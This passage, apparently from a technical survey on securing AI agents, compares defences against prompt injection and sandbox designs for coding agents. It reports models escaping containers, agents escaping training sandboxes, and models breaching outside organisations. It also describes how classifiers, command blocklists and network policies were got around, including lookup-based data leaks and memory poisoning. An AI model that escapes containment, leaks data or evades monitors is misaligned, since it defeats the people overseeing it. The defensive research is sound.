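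2. A concrete planner binds each invented tool to an installed one. Software first discards installed tools with unrelated descriptions, and a model then judges the remaining pairs one at a time. QuickRide's description can't argue against MetroHail, because the model never considers the two together.
3. A checker follows the labels through the program before anything runs. It rejects a binding that would, for example, send bank details to an email tool without clearance for financial data.
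4. The program runs in a container without access to files. It has to ask the orchestrator for every tool call, and each tool runs in its own container with only the privileges it needs.

The checker in the third step would catch the leak in the five-line program. It assumes that either branch of a conditional may run, so it passes the condition's label to every variable that either branch could change. For a loop, it repeats the analysis until the labels stop changing, since a secret may take several iterations to reach an outgoing call. To keep the analysis manageable, ACE allows only a small subset of Python, without `break` statements or code that changes itself.

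The orchestrator also checks the type of each tool's output. When QuickRide returned instructions instead of a fare, ACE reported MetroHail's correct fare and a type error for QuickRide.

ACE never called the attacker's tool in the 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in tool results. It used the right tool in 60% to 85% of cases, depending on the models. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks from the software company LangChain, ACE with GPT-4.1 solved 95.0% of the tasks with one tool, 80.0% of those with 26 tools and 85.7% of the database questions. An average request took between 12 and 21 seconds and cost between $0.01 and $0.27. The cost grows with the number of invented and installed tools, because a model may have to compare every pair.

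In 2,000 trials on ASB, ACE called an attacker's tool three times. Li and colleagues don't count these as failures because the tool's description matched the user's request and the injection didn't cause the calls. That is fair in a test of injections, but operators still have the same problem as with Progent, because a hostile tool with a plausible description can get into the plan. ACE also handles only one request at a time, and its designers can't formally guarantee the label checks because Python's behaviour is too complicated.

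### FIDES: deciding when to look

Neither CaMeL nor ACE lets the planner revise its program after reading a tool result. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, keeps the ordinary agent loop and labels the planner's context. If the planner reads an untrusted email, its context and every later decision become untrusted. The orchestrator then blocks any call that requires a trusted decision.

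FIDES is designed to keep the context trusted for as long as possible. When part of a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, the orchestrator stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or ask a quarantined model a question about its contents. The planner can also read the contents itself, but the context then takes on the more restrictive label.

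How often the planner has to look at the data depends on the task. A task is data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the data contain, as when a user asks the agent to forward the latest email. It is data-dependent if the right calls depend on what the agent finds. The researchers classified 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and about 43% of the tasks in each of its banking and Slack sets as data-dependent.

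The following table shows utility with GPT-4o when nobody attacks the agent:

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary planner, labels and policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, labels and policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovered much of the utility lost to the policy, except on the travel tasks. Most travel tools could already run in an untrusted context, so FIDES's variables didn't help there, and GPT-4o often used them badly. With the reasoning model o1, travel utility rose to 68%.

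Without a policy, attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary planner and 21 times against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because the FIDES planner could read a hostile variable and carry on. With the policy on, no attack succeeded against any planner, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

The labels made this test easier than real use. AgentDojo doesn't come with trust labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. An operator has to label an inbox or an issue tracker without knowing where the attacks will come from, and an injection in a field wrongly marked as trusted would reach the planner.

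FIDES also deliberately allows one kind of leak. It tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an outsider can infer from the order of the tool calls. Preventing this leak would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret, which the researchers consider too restrictive.

### Planning around the policy

The planner in FIDES isn't given the policies that apply to its tools, so it sometimes reads data it doesn't need and then can't finish the task. Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, puts each tool's policy in the tool's description and shows the planner how reading a variable will affect later calls. Before reading a variable, the planner is supposed to explain why the read is necessary and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

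Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, after which the orchestrator relabels it as trusted. Suppose an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential call. The user could approve each call separately or endorse the email once. Endorsing the email saves nine interruptions, but it also marks any hostile content the user overlooked as trusted. Separate approvals would give the user ten chances to notice that content, though the user may read the later requests less carefully. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these prompts to later work.

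They also object to how researchers usually measure the downsides of such defences. In a typical comparison, the protected agent may never break policy, while the undefended agent acts without asking for approval. Real products often stop for approval before a consequential action, so an operator should count how many approvals each design needs. Their measure, TCR@k, is the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals.

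With o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent that asks for approval before every consequential call completed 24.3% of tasks without any approvals. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, while FIDES reached 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%), but it needed 19.2 approvals across its completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES.

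On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, attackers diverted an ordinary agent from its task in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no human approvals. This result is less impressive than it looks because the user's tasks, posting a comment or upvoting a post, don't require reading what strangers have written. For all these counts, the researchers also assume that people approve every legitimate request and catch every hostile one.

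### What the LLMbda calculus proves

CaMeL has leaks, but Garby and colleagues prove that label tracking misses nothing in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Its basic operations include sending a prompt to a model, making a temporary copy of a conversation and clearing it. A developer can use these operations to write the dual-model pattern as an ordinary program, so the pattern does not have to be built into the architecture.

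Every value and every conversation in LLMbda has a label. If a model replies with code, the code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. An injection may well cause the model to write a hostile program, but everything that program computes stays marked as untrusted.

The main theorem is a form of noninterference. Suppose an agent runs twice with inputs that differ only in their untrusted parts, and an observer sees only the trusted results. Ideally, the observer couldn't tell the runs apart. Because a language model's replies are random, the theorem compares the probabilities of the visible results. The one exception is that untrusted input may affect whether a run finishes, and a run that the policy blocks counts as unfinished.

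The exception has a limit. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities of visible result q with the two inputs, and let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities that the runs don't finish. Then

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2, with the sum over all visible results q.

If the runs fail to finish 4% and 2% of the time, the bound is 0.03. If they always finish, the bound is zero, and the visible results have exactly the same probabilities.

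The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes during a run. FIDES has a guarantee for one agent loop, and CaMeL has no comparable proof. Garby and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a system for verifying mathematics by computer, and they also verified the interpreter that calls the model. A mistake in a separate implementation is therefore less of a worry than usual.

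However, the proof can't establish that somebody labelled the data correctly or chose a sensible policy. Developers will also need exceptions, so LLMbda has an explicit command for endorsing a value as trustworthy, and auditors can search for where it is used. Another theorem shows that endorsing data this way doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda with its policy checks on had about the same utility as CaMeL with its checks off. Turning on CaMeL's checks halved its utility. Two of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded, which doesn't contradict the theorem because it holds only relative to the labels and the policy.

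### Programs that must type-check

LLMbda is a new language, so developers would have to rewrite their software to use it. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, instead use Haskell, an established language whose types describe what a program may do as well as what it returns. A Haskell function that writes a file or uses the network has a type that says so. In their system, ELBA, each request to the model goes through four steps:

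1. The developer lists the functions that the model may use and specifies the type its program must have.
2. The model writes a Haskell program.
3. The type checker compares the program with the required type. If they don't match, the model receives the error and tries again. Nothing has run yet.
4. The program runs. It can call the model again and pass on data that it has just read.

Suppose a public calculator must return an integer, and a hostile user asks it to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. Even if the model writes a program that does both, the checker rejects it, because a program that deletes files has a different type from one that only computes a number.

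Types can also restrict where data comes from. Zhou and colleagues built an agent that may add a reference to a bibliography only if the reference comes from DBLP, a database of computer-science publications. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of a type called `Trusted Bib`, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create one. The agent can sort and filter entries but can't make one up. Across 100 tasks, it wrote 925 citations without an error, while an ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

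The same method works for files. A program receives a token that stands for one directory, rather than a path written as text. It can narrow the token to a file inside the directory, but an attempt to reach anything outside it fails when the program runs. The tool that wrote reports to any file name would have been safe with such a token.

ELBA differs from CaMeL most in the fourth step. After a program reads data, it can pass that data to a subagent, a new model call that writes the next program. That program must also pass the type check, and a parent can tighten its subagent's limits but never loosen them. ELBA therefore keeps the agent loop and adds a check on every turn.

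A type checker can't determine in advance which web page a program will read, so information-flow labels must be checked during the run. ELBA does this with LIO, an existing Haskell library. The type check ensures that the generated program can act only through LIO, and LIO stops a forbidden flow just before it happens. A subagent can run in its own compartment, so that what it reads affects its own label and not its parent's. Unlike a quarantined model, the subagent keeps its tools, although it can do less with them once it has read untrusted data.

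Models had little trouble with Haskell. They averaged 0.13 retries per run, and only 7 of 2,688 runs reached the retry limit.

### A test in which the model always obeys

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with four recent models. All four resisted every attack in the benchmark even with the policies off, so the standard test could not measure the policies' effect. The researchers therefore removed the models' resistance by changing what the subagents received. Whenever a subagent received data containing an injection, ELBA deleted its real task and gave it only that data, so the attacker's text became its only instructions.

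The suite pairs 21 user tasks with 5 attacks, giving 105 cases. The researchers ran each case seven times per model, so the counts below are out of 735 runs.

| Model | Attacks resisted, policies off | Attacks resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
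| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded with the policies off and none succeeded with them on, but utility fell from 67–76% to 40–48%. The policy lowers an agent's privileges to those of whoever supplied the data it has read, so it also blocks legitimate tasks that ask the agent to act on a stranger's message.

The perfect score depends on reclassifying 29 of the 2,940 runs, which AgentDojo's software counted as successful attacks because the agent had opened a particular web address. The researchers reviewed all 29 and found that opening the address had broken no security rule. Their conclusion seems reasonable, since the policies block requests that could carry private data out.

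This is better evidence than most results on AgentDojo because it doesn't depend on how well a model resists persuasion. But it tests only five fixed goals. The subagents did what the attacker's text told them to, but nobody rewrote that text to look for harmful actions that the policies permit, as an attacker who knew the policies would do first.

### Does the plan have to come first?

The forced test did not include CaMeL. Zhou and colleagues compared CaMeL's utility with ELBA's separately, using the ordinary attacks. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the four models.

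| System | Tasks completed without an attack, out of 21 | Tasks completed under direct attack, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| ELBA, policies on | 8–10 | 43–52 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 4–6 | 23–30 |
| ELBA, policies off | 14–18 | 78–93 |
| CaMeL, policies off | 13–17 | 56–82 |

With policies on, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL, but it took about three times as long overall because it calls the model again whenever it needs to respond to data. Zhou and colleagues attribute CaMeL's lower utility to its separation of planning from data. Designers of these systems disagree mainly about whether that separation is necessary.

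Li and colleagues argue for fixing the plan first because a program that can't change is much easier to reason about than one that grows as the agent reads. A checker can examine every path through a fixed program and reject it before the first tool call. ELBA and FIDES detect some violations only mid-run, when the agent may already have sent one message and be about to send another. A fixed plan also limits the harm from wrong labels. If an operator wrongly marks a web page as trusted, the page can't add steps to CaMeL's plan, because the planner never read it. In FIDES or ELBA, a planner that reads the page could follow its instructions with full privileges.

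However, many useful tasks, such as fixing report 212, cannot be planned without seeing the data first. A fixed program can contain conditionals, but only for situations that the planner foresaw. ELBA's bibliography agent can look at one search result, notice that its keywords were poor and write a better search. Garby and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that correct label tracking already provides the isolation intended by the dual-model pattern. On that view, keeping the planner from reading the data reduces utility without adding security.

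The comparison between ELBA and CaMeL supports the second position less than its headline result suggests. With policies off, CaMeL still fixes its plan first, but ELBA completed only about 15% more tasks overall. In the runs without an attack, the difference was within the margin of error for all four models. ELBA's score is double CaMeL's only when policies are on, and the two systems enforce different policies. Some of CaMeL's lower utility may therefore come from its policy rather than its fixed plan.

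CaMeL's results also show that a fixed program can complete some data-dependent tasks. The FIDES researchers classify nine of the 21 Slack tasks as data-dependent. With GPT 5.4 and policies turned off, CaMeL completed 17 tasks, so it must have completed at least five of those nine.

The argument about bad labels seems the strongest reason to fix the plan in advance when the user can describe the whole job, such as paying a known supplier or sending a weekly summary. When the job is to repair a bug, the planner or a subagent has to learn from the bug report, and labels suit the maintainer's way of working quite well. Reading the report makes the agent's context untrusted, but the agent can still edit and test its own copy of the repository if the policy treats those steps as harmless. The policy then requires approval for the pull request, which the maintainer would review anyway.

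### What products use in 2026

The products these researchers describe use simpler controls. Kolluri and colleagues report that GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code runs read-only tools automatically but asks the user before running others. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's computer-use agent also ask for confirmation before consequential actions. Google Chrome's Agent Origin Sets restrict which websites an agent can read or change. Like labels, these sets depend on where data comes from, but they apply to whole sites rather than individual values.

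Claude Code combines a sandbox with rules that match the text of shell commands. Zhou and colleagues cite a user's March 2026 bug report that Claude Code checked only the first of several joined commands against its list of forbidden ones. They also note that such rules don't cover what a permitted script does, the same gap that red teams found in other agents' guardrails. A typed program avoids both problems if the agent never needs a shell.

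The researchers have published code for FIDES, ACE and ELBA, but all three are prototypes. Adopting one would mean writing a policy for every tool and labelling every source of data, and judging by the utility figures, users would probably notice the restrictions. Prudentia may be the easiest to introduce into a product that already asks for approval, since its labels would mostly reduce how often the product has to ask.

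## Sandboxing the code an agent runs

A typed program may not need a shell, but the bug-fixing agent still has to run the project's tests, and a contract on the `run_tests` tool doesn't limit what the tests do once they start. The maintainer can run them in a sandbox, where controls outside the test code limit its use of files, the network and the operating system.

### What happens after the call

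Suppose the orchestrator checks a call to `run_tests` and approves it:

1. The worker starts the test program as a process.
2. That process starts others, such as a compiler, a package installer or a script from the repository.
3. Each process opens files and network connections through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system.
4. The orchestrator receives the output when the tests finish.

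The orchestrator cannot observe anything between the first step and the last. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, explains that an application cannot monitor or control what a subprocess does.

Longer lists of forbidden commands don't solve the problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, including one on the ShellSieve system. A language model proposed ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub, and ShellSieve ran the proposals in a sandbox to see which worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

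The kernel handles every system call, so a limit set there applies to every process, however it started. Pasquini and colleagues want guardrails at this level, under a policy that only the user can change. But they see little security benefit in policing individual commands inside the worker. If the worker holds no secrets and can't reach anything valuable, hostile code can delete everything in it without doing much harm.

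### What each layer blocks

A limit that the kernel enforces stops working if hostile code takes over that kernel, so it matters which kernel the code can attack. The table starts with the lightest form of isolation.

| Layer | What it limits | Can hostile code attack the host's kernel? |
|---|---|---|
| File-access rules | The files and directories a process may read or write | Yes |
| System-call filter | The kinds of request a process may make to the kernel | Yes, but through fewer routes |
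| Container | The files, processes and networks a program can see, and the resources it can use | Yes |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | Direct access to the host's kernel | Only indirectly, through gVisor |
| Virtual machine | Access to anything outside a simulated computer with its own kernel | Only after escaping the virtual machine |

The first two layers can be very fast. *Sandlock* (2026), which uses restrictions of this kind, is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds and run programs at close to normal speed. Claude Code's sandbox also relies on the host's kernel. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap to restrict file access, and Anthropic offers an optional system-call filter that blocks one type of local connection. But the sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic warns that the file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain moments) run directly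 on the user's machine unless the user puts the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

Containers are convenient for packaging software, but a single kernel bug exposes every container on the machine, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. gVisor reduces this exposure by placing a separate program between the container and the kernel to intercept system calls. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a plain container but says its guarantees may be weaker than a virtual machine's.

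*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports gVisor's overhead in one healthcare deployment. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and reading files in sequence was roughly 20% to 40% slower. Each model response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would barely have noticed the network delay. An agent that compiles a large project reads many more files and would probably lose more time. According to *Sandlock*, gVisor can also cause compatibility problems with build tools.

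A virtual machine runs its own kernel on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. MicroVMs are stripped-down versions that start faster. Firecracker, which Amazon built for short cloud jobs, leaves out USB and graphics support, among other things, according to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026). *Tracekit Box* reports boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds and gives every job its own machine. *Sandlock* argues that such machinery is excessive for a Python command that takes 50 milliseconds. This is a good argument against booting a machine for every command, but a bug-fixing job can boot one machine and use it for dozens of model calls.

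The comparison with lighter layers is less settled than the table may suggest. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for macOS, acknowledges that it is hard to rank microVMs against Seatbelt, the policy system in the macOS kernel. The ranking depends on the attacker. Seatbelt's file rules are enough to stop an agent from deleting the wrong directory, but they are a poor defence against code that exploits a kernel bug.

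### Containers under attack

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tests whether models can break out of containers. Each of the benchmark's 18 tasks has a known weakness that the researchers deliberately added, such as a careless setting, a flaw in the container software or a kernel bug. The model starts with a shell inside the container and succeeds if it reads a file outside. A virtual machine surrounds the container so that a successful escape does no damage.

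GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both did well on tasks with careless settings but never solved one at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost about a dollar. Soon after the benchmark's release, the researchers tested newer models with a budget 40 times as large, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. In all 14 of its failed attempts, its own exploits crashed the sandbox.

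These rates don't show how often a model would escape from a well-configured, fully patched container, because every container in the test had a known hole. But the red-team attacks on security agents showed that operators do leave such holes. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary Docker containers as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

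The benchmark doesn't test escapes from virtual machines, so it can't show that virtual machines would contain an attacker. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. The case for virtual machines therefore rests mostly on their architecture, in which an attacker has to defeat the hypervisor as well as the guest's kernel.

### Sandboxes that failed in 2026

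The companies that build the most capable models have had trouble containing them. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) cites a report in which OpenAI describes several cases of agents escaping from different sandboxes during training. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency.

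Even containment specialists can misconfigure a sandbox. While Marchand and colleagues were developing their benchmark, models found four unintended escape routes. Two of these used default login details in the virtual machine meant to contain the experiment.

The agent software can have flaws of its own. At the Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 hacking contest, researchers demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only manipulated the model's output, so each entry had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use. Rashidi also lists two flaws in Claude Code, since patched, that let a hostile project run code or steal data before the user agreed to trust the project.

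An operator can catch some mistakes by testing the sandbox before each job. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) run a set of probes to confirm that every restriction works, and the job doesn't start if any probe fails. For the bug-fixing agent, the probes could try to read a file outside the repository and connect to a forbidden site, but they would miss any way around the restrictions that nobody thought to test.

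### Separating the worker from the orchestrator

The sandbox has to isolate the worker from the orchestrator as well as from the host, because the orchestrator holds the secrets and sets the policy. Pasquini and colleagues recommend never running the two in the same container, keeping their directories separate, and putting them on different network segments with only the necessary ports open. The network separation is mandatory if the orchestrator runs directly on the host.

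That leaves the orchestrator two channels, one for sending commands and receiving their output and another for collecting finished files. Command output can be dangerous to the orchestrator as well as to the model. If the orchestrator inserts the output into a shell command or a database query, part of it may run as code. The orchestrator should therefore treat all output as plain data and leave nearly all tools to the worker.

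Privileged tools such as nmap still get their own workers with narrow interfaces, and those workers' traffic has to pass the same network checks as the main worker's.

Abdollahi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the supervisor, the program that enforces the policy and keeps the logs. If the supervisor runs in the agent's virtual machine, hostile code that takes over the machine can rewrite the policy and the logs. If it runs on the host, its safety depends on the host's software. Airlock instead gives the agent and the supervisor two separate virtual machines, and the hardware protects each machine's memory from the other and from the host. All the agent's file and network requests go through the supervisor's machine.

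An agent that controls its own kernel still can't read the supervisor's credentials or alter its logs, provided that the supervisor and the trusted firmware remain secure. On a development board that approximates the intended hardware, a prototype of Airlock slowed file access and short network messages by less than 15%, but it cut network throughput by half or more. Airlock requires modified firmware, so few operators could use it now. It also can't stop an agent from misusing a service that the policy allows.

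### Network access through an outside proxy

A sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access, because neither limit is enough alone. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with free network access could send out any secret it can read, and an agent with free file access could escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

A system-call filter is too coarse to control network access on its own. It has access only to a numeric address and a port, and encryption usually hides the rest. *AgentBouncer* (2026) gives the example that installing a package can look the same at this level as sending stolen data to an attacker. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that lists of permitted addresses also go out of date because outside services change their addresses.

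A proxy outside the worker can make finer distinctions:

1. A firewall blocks every connection from the worker except the one to the proxy.
2. The worker sends its web request to the proxy.
3. The proxy compares the request with an allowlist and denies anything the list doesn't cover.
4. The proxy either forwards the request or returns an error.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a proxy whose rules can match the path and type of a request as well as the site. To apply them, the proxy has to read requests inside the encrypted connection. It immediately returns the reason for each refusal, so tools fail instead of hanging. The policy can also change during a job. For example, setup can run under one policy, and another can take effect before the agent's first command.

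The proxy in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) checks only where a connection goes, so an agent allowed to reach a domain can use the whole service there. In some coding tasks described in *Avalon-M1*, for example, Go's public package service also supplied later versions of the repository, so an agent might have downloaded a finished fix. A permitted site that accepts uploads can also receive stolen data. Allowing only downloads reduces this risk, but a download request can still carry data in its web address.

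The safest policy for running tests is to block all network access. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* makes this the usual setting for sandboxes and requires approval when a task needs the internet. The proxy that connects a sandbox to the internet needs limits too, since an attacker may take it over. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, firewall rules stop a compromised proxy from reaching the host and private networks.

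### Using secrets on the worker's behalf

The worker may need a service that requires a password or token. Claude Code on the web, which runs in Anthropic's cloud, handles this without giving the worker the real token:

1. The version-control program in the sandbox sends its request to an outside proxy, along with a credential of limited scope.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the request. For example, it confirms that new code is going to the permitted branch.
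3. The proxy attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

*Who Grades the Agent?* uses a similar relay for access to language models. By default, the relay forwards only requests for model output, because the provider's other services might let one run leave files for another or let the agent search the web without going through the proxy.

A compromised worker can't steal a token it never receives, but it can still send requests for the proxy to carry out, so the proxy needs a strict contract for each service. Where a proxy isn't practical, NVIDIA recommends giving the sandbox only the credentials the current task needs, preferably as short-lived tokens.

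### Short-lived workers

A sandbox that stays in use for months can accumulate old credentials, private code and downloaded programs, all of which are useful to an attacker. NVIDIA suggests either creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding the existing one on a schedule, such as once a week. Deleting the old sandbox also removes any hostile program still running in it, but doesn't affect files that have already left it.

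Frequent rebuilding takes time because each new worker needs the project's compiler and packages. A disk image with these already installed can avoid most of the delay, as long as it contains nothing from an earlier job.

### NVIDIA's controls

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory and recommends six more.

| Control | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known destinations | Mandatory | Prevents data theft and remote control |
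| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Protects files that run automatically, such as shell startup files |
| Block writes to agent configuration, wherever it is stored | Mandatory | Protects hooks, skills and tool settings that often run outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Hides secrets and details of the user's machine |
| Sandbox the whole development environment | Recommended | Covers hooks and local tool servers as well as shell commands |
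| Use virtualisation to provide a separate kernel | Recommended | Limits the damage from kernel bugs |
| Ask every time an action would break a limit | Recommended | Prevents an attacker from reusing an earlier approval |
| Supply only the secrets a task needs | Recommended | Limits what a compromised agent can use |
| Rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Clears out old code and credentials |

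The mandatory controls block simple attacks that don't need a kernel bug. Leaving virtualisation optional is reasonable if such bugs are hard to exploit, but the container tests suggest that exploiting them is becoming much easier. Pasquini and colleagues are also stricter about secrets and allow none in the worker. For an agent that runs strangers' code, the stricter advice on both points seems right.

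### The bug-fixing agent's sandbox

The maintainer could run the worker in a microVM with these limits:

| Action | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Its copy of the repository, the compiler and installed packages | The maintainer's other files, other jobs, and all keys and tokens |
| Write | Source and test files in that copy, and a temporary directory | Agent settings, skills and hooks, including any stored in the repository |
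| Reach | The package registry during setup, for downloads only | Every network destination once the agent starts, including the orchestrator's internal services |

The orchestrator fetches report 212 with its own token, sends commands to the worker, collects the finished patch and opens the pull request, so the worker never needs access to the tracker or GitHub.

Some of these limits are stronger than others. The maintainer's personal files aren't in the virtual machine, so hostile code can't read them without escaping it. The agent settings stored in the repository are in the machine, and code that takes over its kernel could change them, so the orchestrator should also reject any patch that touches those files. If a fix requires a new setting, the maintainer has to make that change by hand.

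### What restrictions cost in completed tasks

Davidovich and colleagues measured how much such limits hinder agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes through a command line. They tested 12 agents, three times per task, under three policies. The loosest gave the agent root (administrator) access and unrestricted network access. The middle one removed only root access. The strictest also limited the network to an allowlist and made most of the file system read-only.

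Under the strictest policy, every agent's success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. Faulty scoring on two other tasks made the drop in success rates look slightly larger than it was.

Two of the agents show where the losses arose:

| Agent | Root, no restrictions | Root removed | Strictest policy |
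|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |

For both, most or all of the loss came from removing root, and the network and file limits added little. Three trials per task are too few to measure small differences reliably. Root inside a virtual machine controls only that machine's kernel, and Pasquini and colleagues say that running the worker's tasks as root mostly doesn't matter unless another insecure setting makes it dangerous. An operator might therefore avoid much of the loss by letting the agent run as root in a virtual machine, though Davidovich and colleagues did not test this.

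Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they learned of each limit only when a command failed. Most of the additional failures were timeouts or wrong solutions, and few agents stopped early. Explaining the limits at the start, or giving a clear reason when a command is refused, might reduce wasted effort.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask the user to approve each command instead of relying on a sandbox, and users soon get tired of this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

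A controlled study by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic ran the study to support its own alternative to approvals, but the decline within sessions is hard to dismiss.

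An agent in a sandbox needs fewer permission prompts because it can act freely within fixed limits. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced these prompts by 84%. The maintainer wouldn't have to approve edits, test runs or temporary files, and could pay closer attention to a request to access a new website. However, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes.

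Remembering approvals also reduces prompts, but an attacker can exploit a remembered approval later. NVIDIA gives the example of a user who allows one legitimate change to a shell startup file. If the software treats that answer as permission for every later change, hostile code can edit the same file without a prompt, and the shell will run the new contents the next time it starts.

Many users grant even wider permission. As of June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent to allowing every command. NVIDIA recommends asking the user for approval every time. This would worsen approval fatigue unless the sandbox makes such requests rare.

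Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to review each action in place of the user. In the same study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. After outside testers helped strengthen it, it still missed 7% of a set of attacks designed to defeat it. The classifier is a useful addition to a sandbox, but like other detectors it can be wrong. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

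### Red Hat's three-tier test

Tests of sandboxes often depend on whether the model agrees to attack. In May 2026, Roy Belio of Red Hat removed this uncertainty by using a version of Alibaba's Qwen model without its ability to refuse. He connected it to OpenClaw and sent 91 hostile prompts under each of three configurations:

- Tier 0 had no controls, and tools ran beside the agent's keys and tokens.
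- Tier 1 moved the tools to a separate container without readable secrets and restricted its network access.
- Tier 2 added a classifier that screened prompts for injections.

| Attack | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 50–67% | 0% | 0% |
| Taking control of the container cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Hiding instructions through encoding | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Escaping the sandbox | 50% | 38% | 0% |
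| Misusing tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Planting hostile text in memory or settings | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

Moving the tools away from the secrets had the clearest effect. The classifier stopped the remaining encoded instructions and escape prompts but missed plain requests to open a remote connection or send a file to an attacker. Neither measure reliably prevented tool misuse.

This was one person's proof of concept. Its 91 prompts covered 15 kinds of probe, or about six prompts each. A change from 17% to 33% may therefore reflect a single prompt, so the apparent rise in memory attacks at Tier 2 is weak evidence that the classifier made anything worse.

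The sandbox at Tier 1 was also weaker than intended. It was an ordinary container with almost every privilege switched on, because the program that received the agent's commands needed some of them. Belio tried eight ways to gain administrator rights from inside, and all failed because the agent's commands ran as an ordinary user. He warns against relying on this protection, which nobody had designed and a kernel bug could defeat.

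He did find a way out through the network. The policy let the worker send website-name lookups to any server, and such lookups can carry stolen data. His first fix limited them to the address of the cluster's own lookup service, but it didn't work because the cluster translates that address before it applies the policy. A rule that identified the service by its label worked, but a lookup service that forwards unfamiliar names to the internet can still leak data. The bug-fixing agent can avoid this by leaving all lookups to the proxy.

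Memory attacks got past all three tiers because the agent wrote the hostile text to its own workspace, where it was meant to have write access. The attacks required no forbidden file or network connection, and a request to remember something for later looked much like an ordinary user request.

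## Isolating the files, messages and memory an agent produces

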